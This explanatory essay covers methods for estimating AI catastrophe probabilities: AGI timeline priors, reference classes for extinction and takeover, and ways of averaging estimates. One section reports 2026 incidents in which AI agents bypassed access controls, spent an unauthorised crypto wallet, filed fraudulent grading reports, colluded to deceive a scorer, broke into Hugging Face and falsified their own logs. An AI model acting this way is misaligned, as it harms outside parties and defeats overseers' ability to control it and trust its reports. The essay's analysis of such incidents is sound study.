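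| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high forecast also gives 80% weight to a late start date, which removes most of the record of failure. Because each extreme combines several one-sided choices, Davidson thought the range between them, 1% to 18%, was unlikely to be too narrow. The range shows how the answer varies across inputs that one person found reasonable, so it is not a statistical confidence interval.

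Robin Hanson reviewed the work before publication. His *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that make readers search for them. In Davidson's work, the most important assumptions to look for are the weights in the table, all of which he set by intuition.

Readers can also misread the outputs. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, misstates Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His best guess is about 0.3%, and 4% is his probability of AGI by 2036 with calendar years as trials. The guide also labels his final probabilities as those of transformative AI, although he was forecasting AGI.

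The 8% already accounts for the possibility that AGI cannot exist, so it covers the first two of the three factors in a forecast of disaster. Multiplying it by a further 90% for "AGI is possible" would count the same doubt twice.

### Whether research is a series of independent trials

The model treats each year as another toss of a coin with an unknown bias. But research builds on earlier results, and nobody could have completed all the steps to AGI in 1957. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method "useless" for this reason. He objected that research has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one whose chance of success could be used to estimate the chances of all the later ones.

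Davidson accepted that the assumption is false but argued that it hardly affects the answer. He built another version in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, and kept the original 25% chance of success in the first century. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and to 6.9% with a hundred, because success in the early years becomes almost impossible, which leaves more of the 25% for later. A version in which the breakthroughs must come in a fixed order is also within a factor of two of the original after about fifty years.

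This is a good reply to the complaint about coin tosses, but it works only if the forecaster doesn't know how many breakthroughs remain. Suppose three independent breakthroughs are still missing after 64 years of trying, and Laplace's rule applies to each. Each then has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, and the chance of getting all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. That figure is too pessimistic if success with one problem makes the others look easier. If the breakthroughs are treated as independent, forecasters would learn nothing about the last three even from a field that had already made 997 of 1,000.

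A related worry is that the same method would give a respectable probability to any wild ambition, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson answered that the inputs would be different, because people have been looking for the stone for much longer, no serious field is now working on it, and there is more reason to think it impossible. All of this is true, but it means that the formula does not prevent bad forecasts. The forecaster has to do that by using judgement to choose sensible inputs.

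### The missing failures

Besides dividing by three, Davidson gave two replies to the objection that his list contains only successes. First, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field is still working on the problem. Researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a long record of trials suggests that a project is more like the successes. Second, most experts considered AGI feasible, which separates it from many failed ideas.

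Polywater supports the first reply because chemists dropped it within about a dozen years, but alchemy counts against the reply because people tried to make gold for many centuries. The reply works better in fields where researchers can quickly find out that they are wrong.

A better remedy would be to find the failures. Davidson proposed listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, then checking how well his method would have predicted their arrival. He also suggested collecting predictions from between 1850 and 1920 that seemed crazy at the time and counting how many came true. Either list would include projects that later histories left out. He left both as future work, so the most important number in the forecast still comes from a list of successes.

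### Leaving out what AI systems can do

Davidson deliberately left out of the forecast what AI systems can do, which is the most obvious objection to it. He meant the forecast as a prior that people would update with evidence about progress, and he said that anyone confident in that evidence should rely less on the prior.

He acknowledged that leaving it out made his near-term probabilities too high. In 2021 he judged that AI was not close to matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and was not improving fast enough to do so within a few years. As a simple correction, he assumed that nobody would build AGI by 2025, which lowered his central forecast for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. However, surveys of AI researchers available at the time gave higher probabilities than his for the coming decades, as did a draft study by his colleague Ajeya Cotra of how much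 computing transformative AI might need.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how much the omitted evidence could matter. Suppose our evidence about AI's abilities is ten times as probable if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Davidson's central forecast would then rise from 8% to 47%, his low forecast from 1% to 9%, and his high forecast from 18% to 69%. Evidence of that strength would change the forecast more than any choice among his reference classes.

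## Choosing and counting the cases for a catastrophe estimate

Davidson's method estimates when AGI will arrive. A forecast of disaster also needs the third probability, the chance that the technology does the feared harm once built, and records of research effort contain no information about that. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff tried to estimate this probability from reference classes. The paper won a second prize in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, though Freitas-Groff calls it rough and asks readers not to treat it as definitive.

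He estimated the probability that a superhuman AGI would cause human extinction, and what share of the resources now available to people it would come to control. Davidson's AGI only has to match people, so a forecaster who multiplies their figures is combining forecasts about different machines.

### Six kinds of past case

| Class | What he counted | Average probability of extinction within 50 years | Average for control |
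|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Animals that died out, or lost land, after humans and other capable species appeared | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known extinction risks | Published estimates for asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and others | 0.005% | – |
| Threatening inventions | Inventions that might have seemed able to end humanity | 3.9% | 14% (chance that a major invention transforms the world) |
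| AI incidents | Deaths in a public database of AI failures | 0.07% | 31% (share of the economy that AI might run) |
| Product defects | Faulty cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | – |
| Governments and corporations | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | – | 20% |

The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study compared AI to humans reaching new continents. The species class can be used to quantify that comparison. About half of all species of large land animals died out in the millennia after humans arrived, but other clever animals have caused no similar extinctions. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape. If the other seven caused no extinctions, the average loss per ape species is 50% ÷ 8, or about 6% of large land animal species.

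The best reason to use this class is that most arguments about dangerous AI are about intelligence in general. If intelligent agents tend to seize resources, intelligent animals should have done so too, and we can test that against the fossil record. The best reason against it is that the animals died from hunting and disease, which may have little in common with anything an AI would do. The estimate also depends on which victims are counted. Large animals breed slowly and are easy to wipe out, whereas the projected loss for all mammals over the next century is only 16%. Even among large animals, between 62% and 80% disappeared in Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had evolved alongside humans.

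The average for known extinction risks is about a thousand times lower. These risks are a natural comparison because the case for AGI as a threat to everyone also consists mostly of argument, and because killing everyone is difficult whatever the cause. However, an AGI that pursued a goal could adapt when people resisted it, unlike an asteroid. Each entry in the class is also somebody's model, because there are no outcomes to count, such as extinctions caused by nuclear war. For example, nanotechnology's risk would come from machines that nobody has built, yet it is listed as one in a million per year.

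Freitas-Groff considers the AI-incident class uninformative about extinction, although it has the advantage that future systems will develop out of present ones. He fitted twelve different curves to the deaths recorded since 1982 and extended each curve to 8 billion deaths. Nine curves gave a yearly probability of practically zero, and the other three gave between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000. None of the twelve passed a statistical test of fit. At most a few dozen incidents had killed anyone, so the result depends almost entirely on which curve the forecaster extends.

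An AGI would presumably be a product, so product defects are a possible reference class, and data on them are plentiful. American manufacturers recall about 59% of car models within fifty years, and 8% for a fault that could kill someone. Drug companies withdraw about 1.4% of new drugs for safety reasons. The chance of dying from recalled meat is much lower, about 2 in 10 billion. A high recall rate may reflect caution, because a society that cares more about safety recalls more cars. A fault that kills a driver is also very different from one that kills everybody.

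Governments and corporations are relevant only to the question of control. They combine many minds and can do things no individual can, which makes them the closest existing thing to a superhuman agent. American governments spend 44% of national income, and corporations hold more than half of the world's assets. But these organisations consist of people, who often hand over their resources willingly, so it is hard to tell how much control anyone has lost.

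### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff concludes that reference classes support a prior on extinction by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The range comes from the choice of class, not from any fact about AI. One forecaster might treat AGI as a new genus (a group of related species) of great ape. There are four such genera, and 67% of the genera of large animals died out after ours arrived. Counting the other three as zero, the average is 67% ÷ 4, or about 1 in 6. Another forecaster might treat AGI as one more item on the list of known threats. The average for that class is about 1 in 19,000, which is even lower than Freitas-Groff's lowest figure.

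This makes the collection useful for judging other people's estimates. Apart from the recall rate for car models, the only entries of 50% or more come from large animals killed by humans, when the figure is not divided by the number of apes. Someone who defends a 60% chance of extinction with past cases is therefore probably relying on large animals such as mammoths, and someone who gives 0.01% is probably relying on asteroids. A reader can then ask each person to defend that comparison.

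### Why control comes out higher than extinction

His priors for AGI control run from 5% to 60%, with averages between 16% and 26%. They are higher than his priors for extinction partly because extinction is all or nothing, while control can be partial. Humans now use about half of the world's land, which counts as 50% control even though most of the species that used to live there still exist. The record also contains inventions that transformed the world, such as writing, but no human extinctions, so the count for transformation starts above zero.

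Control is also a broader outcome, since people might deliberately hand much of the economy to AI and be better off. But some outcomes that leave people alive could be nearly as bad as extinction. One of Freitas-Groff's examples is humanity being confined to Earth by force or manipulation, which he thinks could be ten times as likely as extinction. Neither of his two targets covers exactly the bad outcomes, so a forecaster worried about "catastrophe" has to specify which outcomes count.

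The control figures also mix two quantities. The 20% from the government class is a share of resources, while the 14% from the invention class is the chance of a transformation. An AGI that is certain to end up with a fifth of all resources is different from a one-in-five chance that an AGI takes everything. He acknowledges the mixture, which means that the average of 16% to 26% is not a probability of takeover.

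### Counting inventions that did no harm

For the invention class, Freitas-Groff went through a long list of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. None had caused it, so this is a *zero-event count*, a record in which the outcome of interest has never occurred. The count could hardly have been anything but zero, because extinction would leave nobody to record it. There are three common ways to turn n harmless cases into a risk estimate.

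Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary harmless case to the record, gives 1/(n + 2) for the next case. The *Jeffreys prior*, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half of each instead:

0.5/(n + 1)

The third method finds an upper limit on the probability p that an invention ends humanity. If p is the same for every invention, the chance that none of n inventions does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3 and the limit is about 3/n.

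Freitas-Groff counted the inventions in three ways, and his results imply totals of about 81, 9 and 7. The first is the number of individual inventions, and the second is the number of distinct categories. For the third, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies have plausible claims of extinction risk, and used it to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed that threatening.

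| Way of counting | n | Jeffreys | Laplace | 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual inventions | 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Categories | 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 28% | 33% |
| Plausibly threatening | 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 35% | 43% |

Switching from Jeffreys to Laplace at most doubles the estimate, but going from 81 inventions to 7 multiplies it by about ten. The shortcut 3/n is accurate for 81 cases but too high for seven, where it gives 43% and the exact limit is 35%. Seven harmless inventions are weak reassurance, because even if each had a 35% chance of killing everybody, all seven would be harmless 5% of the time.

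### What counts as one invention

The figures for inventions and categories are consistent because they are rates for different units. The 81 inventions fall into nine categories, an average of nine per category. If each invention carries a 0.61% risk, the chance that at least one of nine ends humanity is 1 − 0.9939⁹, or about 5%, which matches the 5% from counting the categories directly.

Before choosing a row, the forecaster has to decide whether AGI means one system or a whole technology, including every version that anyone builds. The category figure fits the whole technology. A forecaster who uses the lower figure, which fits a single system, must also account for all the other systems. The count of seven differs because it uses a stricter standard for what would have seemed threatening, and so describes a narrower class. But one person set that standard long afterwards, and people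 at the time may have feared different things.

Both rules also start from an implausibly high estimate, a 50% chance that the first threatening invention ends humanity when no inventions are on record. Davidson had rejected the same starting point for AGI. Because of this starting point, Freitas-Groff expects his own figures to be too high and suggests treating them as something like an upper bound.

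With one virtual success and a lower first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, Davidson's formula gives a chance of 1/(1,000 + n) after n harmless cases. That is 0.093% after 81 cases and 0.099% after seven, so the count hardly matters. A clean record of this length can refute a high starting probability, but other evidence is needed to justify a low one.

### Yearly risks and risks per event

A catastrophe estimate can't be interpreted without its unit, which may be an event or a period of time. One entry among the known risks puts the chance that a wartime biological attack kills 8 billion people at 0.0087%. Freitas-Groff counted six wartime biological attacks in 200 years, so the yearly risk is 0.0087% × 6/200, or about 0.00026%, and the risk over fifty years is 0.013%. Across the whole class, the average risk per event is about 23 times the average over fifty years.

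A forecaster who wants the chance of harm *if* somebody builds AGI should generally start from the risk per event rather than the risk per year. The yearly risk already includes the chance that no attack takes place, so multiplying it by the probability that somebody builds AGI would discount twice for the chance that nothing happens.

Even a careful author can easily make mistakes when converting probabilities between time periods. The paper's summary of AI incidents mislabels the highest ten-year probability, 0.104%, as the fifty-year probability. At the underlying yearly rate of 0.0104%, the fifty-year probability is about 0.5%.

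The conversion for the species class is less obvious because nobody knows how fast an AGI would act. If it acted at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in its first fifty years. If its pace depended on computation, it might go through the equivalent of human prehistory in that time. He gave weight to both possibilities, so the fifty-year average partly reflects a guess about speed.

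### Cases that share a cause

The limit of 3/n is valid only if the harmless cases are independent trials. The same fear of retaliation may have kept several types of nuclear weapon from being used since 1945, in which case they are closer to one trial than to several. If the 81 inventions amount to nine independent trials, the upper limit is 28% instead of 3.6%.

Assuming independence can also raise an estimate. The paper's figures for large AI companies correspond to one in nine having had a critical incident. If each of nine companies independently has a 1 in 9 chance, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (8/9)⁹, or 65%. If they all use similar software and would fail together, the chance is closer to 11%, though the incident would then involve all nine. Freitas-Groff, who regards full independence as unrealistic, found that treating every company, patent or publication as a separate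 risk made his estimate of the chance of extinction ten to a hundred times higher than treating AI as a single risk.

### Widening the class until the rate looks right

Widening the group beyond the eight apes has no natural stopping point. Dividing the same 50% among about 450 primate species gives 0.11%, and dividing it among roughly 6,500 mammal species gives 0.008%. Each step has some justification, since monkeys and dolphins are also clever. But a forecaster could keep widening the group until the rate matches a number they already had in mind, then report only that rate.

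Freitas-Groff avoids this by listing the results for humans alone, for great apes and for primates side by side. The results range from 0.11% to 50%, which is uncomfortably wide but shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of class. A forecaster who needs a single figure should fix the width of the class before calculating the rates, as with the other rules for including cases.

### Near misses

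In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. A zero-event count records nuclear weapons as a harmless invention, just as it would if nothing had ever gone wrong.

An estimate can include near misses by multiplying how often they happen by how likely each was to end in catastrophe. Suppose that four of the 81 inventions had come close to ending humanity, and that each had a 1 in 10 chance of doing so. The rate would be 4/81 × 1/10, or about 0.5% per invention. This is close to the Jeffreys figure of 0.6%, but it uses information about what happened instead of an imaginary half-disaster.

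The 1 in 10 is the weak point because somebody has to judge it. Petrov's false alarm was also a near miss for nuclear war, so a forecaster must separately estimate how likely such a war is to kill everyone. Still, a forecaster who leaves out near misses implicitly assumes there were none, which is known to be false for nuclear weapons.

### The AI incidents of 2026

The incident data in the 2023 paper date from before AI developers ran very large numbers of agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of its models acting against its intentions in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which also set out how the company would disclose such cases. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the total had reached 19 by mid-October. The earliest dated from January and the latest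 from 6 October, with most in May or June.

Forlini describes several of them. One agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, after repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. In October a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

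The largest incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from the agents' messages and transcripts. METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. What followed took about five days:

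1. Agents that were supposed to be isolated discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.
2. They worked out how to forge the proof of success but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. Large groups of them began looking for ways to deceive the scorer.
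3. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal the answers.
4. Some also found a way to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all on a small scale.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

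### What incidents short of catastrophe can show

Many AI catastrophe scenarios require systems to evade controls, cooperate without permission and conceal what they are doing. Agents did all three in July 2026, so a forecaster can no longer put the probability of those steps near zero. The incidents are much weaker evidence about later steps, such as acquiring the means to kill large numbers of people or surviving a determined attempt to shut them down. Activity fell off after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

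The method in the 2023 paper would reflect almost none of this, because it extrapolates from deaths and the cases above harmed data, money and computer systems. For the curves that include harmless incidents, adding more incidents with no deaths would lower the average toll and might lower the estimated chance that an incident kills everyone. A forecaster therefore has to record how far each incident got towards the feared outcome as well as how much damage it did.

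Different sources can use the same severity label for different levels of harm. OpenAI marked two of the four cases it added in October as "critical", including the download of hospital data. In the database that Freitas-Groff used, a critical incident is one that killed or nearly killed many people, or seriously disrupted important interests at a national or global scale. Adding the two counts would make AI look far more lethal than the evidence supports.

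The published cases don't give a rate either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from the same evaluators who investigated the break-in, includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 came from reports that Anthropic published about its own models. A company that looks hard and publishes what it finds will appear more dangerous than one that does neither. Other cases surface late or not at all. OpenAI learned of three of the four June cases only in August or September, so the most recent months in any such list will look safer than they were. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki site and used it to share tips on cheating, which the company hadn't disclosed. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

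Even a complete list would not settle what counts as one incident. The break-in could be counted as one incident or as 700, one for each agent. The agents encouraged and directed each other, so treating them as 700 independent failures would be a serious mistake, but counting the break-in once would leave out the scale that made the attack possible. METR's account is also limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked data on a small fraction of the activity, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

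The likelihood ratio determines how far the incidents should move an estimate of extinction. If incidents like these are twice as probable in a world where AGI would cause extinction as in one where it wouldn't, an initial estimate of 4%, close to the average for threatening inventions, rises to 7.7%. But plenty of people who expect AI to turn out well also expected early agents to cheat on tests. For them the ratio might be 1.1, which raises the estimate only to 4.4%. Developers also change their practices in response to incidents, so earlier rates may no longer apply. After its incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and monitored more of their activity.

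Better records would help with the factual parts of choosing and counting cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can establish what caused a failure. To calculate a base rate of failure, forecasters would also need the number of comparable runs without failures.

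## Combining the estimates and deciding whether to give a number

Freitas-Groff's reference classes support estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that a superhuman AGI would cause human extinction. A forecaster who wants a single figure has to average these estimates, and the averaging rule can change the result more than adding or dropping a class does.

### Three ways to average

Suppose that one reference class puts the risk of some disaster at 0.01% and another puts it at 10%.

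| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.0001 + 0.1) ÷ 2 | 5.0% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | √(0.0001 × 0.1) | 0.32% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | √(1/9,999 × 1/9), turned back into a probability | 0.33% |

The arithmetic mean is about 15 times the other two. The gap is wider in Freitas-Groff's own results, where the average chance of extinction within fifty years across his classes is 3.75% by the arithmetic mean and 0.032% by the geometric mean of the odds.

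The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the two classes is the right comparison and the forecaster can't tell which. The risk then has a 50% chance of being 10% and a 50% chance of being 0.01%, which averages to 5.0%. The arithmetic mean also suits decisions, because expected losses are proportional to probability. If one engineer gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing today and another gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, a driver who can't tell which engineer is right should take another road.

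The geometric mean of the odds is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the 0.01% fell to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would still be 5.0%, but the geometric mean of the odds would drop to 0.001%. This helps when the person giving the low figure knows something the others don't. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean. The same was true of about 850 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. But those were ordinary questions, and few of the forecasts were close to one in a billion. The geometric mean is also zero if any class has a rate of zero, so Freitas-Groff had to replace his zeros with the next lowest value.

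*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a further objection to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Three experts forecast which of three outcomes will happen, and each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5% although one of the three is certain to happen. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each outcome a third, which adds up to 100%.

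The geometric mean of the probabilities is simple, and on the Metaculus questions it narrowly beat the geometric mean of the odds, perhaps because people there tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes" and this rule gives lower estimates. But its probabilities don't add up to 100%, even with only two outcomes. It gives the disaster a 0.32% chance of happening and a 94.9% chance of not happening.

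Reference classes are more like rival models than like experts who have each weighed all the evidence, so the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is the better default. A forecaster should still report the geometric mean of the odds as well. If the two are far apart, the result depends mostly on how much weight to give the class with the highest estimate.

### Weights that respond to evidence

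Equal weights are only a starting point. Freitas-Groff gives less weight to classes that largely duplicate each other. Otherwise, a forecaster could raise the average from 5.0% to 7.5%, with no new evidence, by entering the 10% class in three slightly different forms.

Weights should also change as evidence comes in, as they did in Davidson's forecast. An event twice as probable under the 10% class as under the 0.01% class raises the 10% class's weight from one-half to two-thirds, and the mixture from 5.0% to 6.7%.

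This affects whether the forecaster should average or update first. Suppose the forecaster finds evidence that is ten times as probable if the disaster is coming as if it isn't, whichever class is right. Averaging first and then updating gives 35%. Updating each class first and then taking a plain average gives 26%, which is too low because the evidence also favours the class that made disaster more likely, and a plain average doesn't give that class more weight. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% in either order, which is one of the main theoretical arguments for using it.

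### Counting the same evidence twice

The forecaster uses a likelihood ratio to adjust the base rate for evidence about AI itself. A base rate of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 3 give a probability of 14%. If the forecaster mistakenly applies the same evidence twice, the result is 32%.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice without noticing. Someone alarmed by the agents that broke into Hugging Face might choose the class of newly capable species because of the break-in, then raise that class's base rate for the same reason. Someone else might treat METR's account and OpenAI's account as two pieces of evidence. The likelihood ratio for the second account has to be calculated given the first, so it is 1 if the second account contains nothing new.

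Experts' estimates cause the same problem. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives another example, in which two experts both start at 50%, find independent evidence, and end at 25%. Each found evidence of 3 to 1 against, which combines to 9 to 1 against, so the combined probability is 10%, lower than either expert's estimate. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%. If they had read the same study, it would be 25% in both cases. Nobody can properly combine two experts' estimates without knowing where each expert started and what evidence each had seen.

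### Arrival multiplied by harm

A forecast for AI can now be carried through:

P(AGI by 2036) × P(extinction within fifty years of its arrival, if it arrives)

For arrival, Davidson's figures on Open Philanthropy's site are 1%, 8% and 18%. For harm, the low and high figures are the ends of Freitas-Groff's range, 0.01% and 17%, and the middle figure is his arithmetic mean, 3.75%.

Before multiplying the harm figure by the chance of arrival, the forecaster has to check that the figure is conditional on arrival. Freitas-Groff's figure is conditional, although his summary describes it as extinction "by 2070", which sounds like a forecast for a calendar date. His method covers the first ten or fifty years after a superhuman AI exists, and he was answering a question from Open Philanthropy that began "Conditional on AGI being developed by 2070".

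Some well-known estimates can't be compared directly because they rest on different assumptions. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* points out that Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5% for catastrophe by 2070 already allows for the possibility that nobody builds the AI, while the 15% used by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, assumes that somebody does. If Carlsmith had thought there was a 50% chance of the AI being built, his 5% would correspond to a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is built. Multiplying his 5% by the chance that the AI is built would count that chance twice.

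The arrival figure needs a similar check. Davidson's 8% already accounts for some probability that AGI is impossible, the growth in research and computing, and the fact that nobody had built AGI yet (explicit in Epoch AI's notation). A forecaster should not count these again, but may still add evidence about what AI systems can do, which the 8% leaves out.

| | Harm 0.01% | Harm 3.75% | Harm 17% |
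|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrival 1%** | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| **Arrival 8%** | 0.0008% | 0.30% | 1.3% |
| **Arrival 18%** | 0.0018% | 0.68% | 3.0% |

Each entry is the chance that AGI arrives by 2036 and then causes extinction within fifty years, so extinction could come as late as 2086. The entries assume that the human-level AGI in Davidson's estimate soon leads to the superhuman AGI in Freitas-Groff's. If it might not, the entries are too high.

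The result depends far more on the harm figure than on the timing. Going from the lowest to the highest chance of arrival multiplies the result by 18 with harm held at 3.75%, while going from the lowest to the highest harm figure multiplies it by about 1,700 with arrival held at 8%. Replacing the arithmetic mean of the harm classes with the geometric mean of their odds cuts the central result from 0.30% to 0.0026%, which is also a larger change than the whole range of timing produces.

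### Replacing the 2021 timing forecast

Davidson's forecast is more than five years old, and AI systems can now do much that they couldn't do then. A forecaster who accounts for this progress might put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 40%, 80% or 95% (illustrative figures, not published forecasts). Moving from 8% to 80% requires evidence that is about 46 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

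With the harm estimate at 3.75%, the new timing estimates give results of 1.5%, 3.0% and 3.6%. The central result is ten times what it was, but moving from the low to the high timing estimate now multiplies the result by only 2.4. Moving from the low to the high harm estimate still multiplies it by about 1,700, from 0.008% to 13% when the probability of arrival is 80%. Even certainty that AGI will arrive would raise the central result only from 3.0% to 3.75%. Once arrival is likely, further work on timelines changes this forecast little, although it still matters a lot for estimating how long people have to prepare.

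### Splitting the harm into steps

Some forecasters break the probability of harm into steps that must all happen. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people who gave probabilities for six such steps. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, close to the 23.2% people gave when asked for the overall probability directly. The essay's own best estimate is 1.6%.

A smaller example shows how the 1.6% and the 18.7% can differ so much. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Most of these are low, because one low step is enough to make the product low, but their average is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%. If the steps vary independently, the average of the products always equals the product of the averages, so the 1.6% must be some other kind of summary. It may fairly describe a typical possibility,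 and it is useful to know that the risk is probably either well below or well above the average. For a decision that depends on the expected loss, the 18.7% is the relevant figure.

### The argument that no number should guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard all such probabilities. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think each fails for extinction from AI.

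One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI extinction has no reference class because it is "an event like no other", though they add that this is a matter of degree. They think animal extinctions and industrial accidents give no evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has an equivalent theory for AI.

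The remaining option is to rely on the personal judgement of people with a good record on other questions. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

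They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

Their last step is the political argument that a government owes people reasons they could reasonably accept when it restricts what they can do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. An expert's hunch doesn't meet that standard, even when it is stated as a percentage.

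The scoring argument is strong for tiny probabilities and weaker for larger ones. By the same formula, it would take roughly 10,000 forecasts to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%, which is still about twenty times the number of questions in Tetlock's tournaments. The table above also supports their main complaint, since reasonable-looking inputs gave estimates from one in a million to 3%.

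But Narayanan and Kapoor still judge the risk themselves. They advise governments not to restrict AI development, and say restrictions would probably increase the danger. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. Their other advice is easier to defend. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

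### Whether the evidence can fix a single value

In February 2026 an essayist argued that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not arrive at a unique probability for an unprecedented catastrophe. Astronomers who disagree about whether an asteroid will hit soon converge, because each new observation of its orbit bears directly on the question. People who disagree about AI, however, hold different theories of what causes disaster. If two theories predicted the evidence so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the evidence leaves each person's probability unchanged.

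New evidence can even widen the disagreement between people's estimates. If an AI finds many unknown software flaws, one person sees a dangerous ability and another sees a tool for fixing software. Some definitions of the outcome make the disagreement harder to resolve. For example, nobody can ever observe a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, because a recovery might always come later.

The essay's claim that the ratio is 1 is weak because it assumes that the rival theories fit the record equally well, and real theories usually differ at least a little in what they lead people to expect. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study found much the same pattern in practice, since even the best test question would have closed little of the gap between the two groups. Either way, the essay sensibly recommends that both sides name an event that would have to come before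 the catastrophe and agree in advance which way it would move their estimates.

None of this makes every probability equally good. It implies a range whose width depends on how many theories deserve to be taken seriously.

### Unknown ways of surviving

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) doubts that even a range is possible. It examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection. Technical obstacles might prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, people might ban it, it might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

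Grossi first shows that this treats the layers as more separate than they are. The best way to oversee a powerful AI may be to use another AI that has harmless goals. If nobody can build an AI with harmless goals, half of the possible methods of oversight are lost as well, so oversight fails 75% of the time and the probability of doom rises to 9.4%. A ban is also a form of oversight, and accounting for that raises the probability to 10.4%.

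There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one such layer with a 50% chance of failing halves the original figure to 3.1%. If the layer contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the figure falls to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many there are or how they would interact, so Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible basis for a number or even a range.

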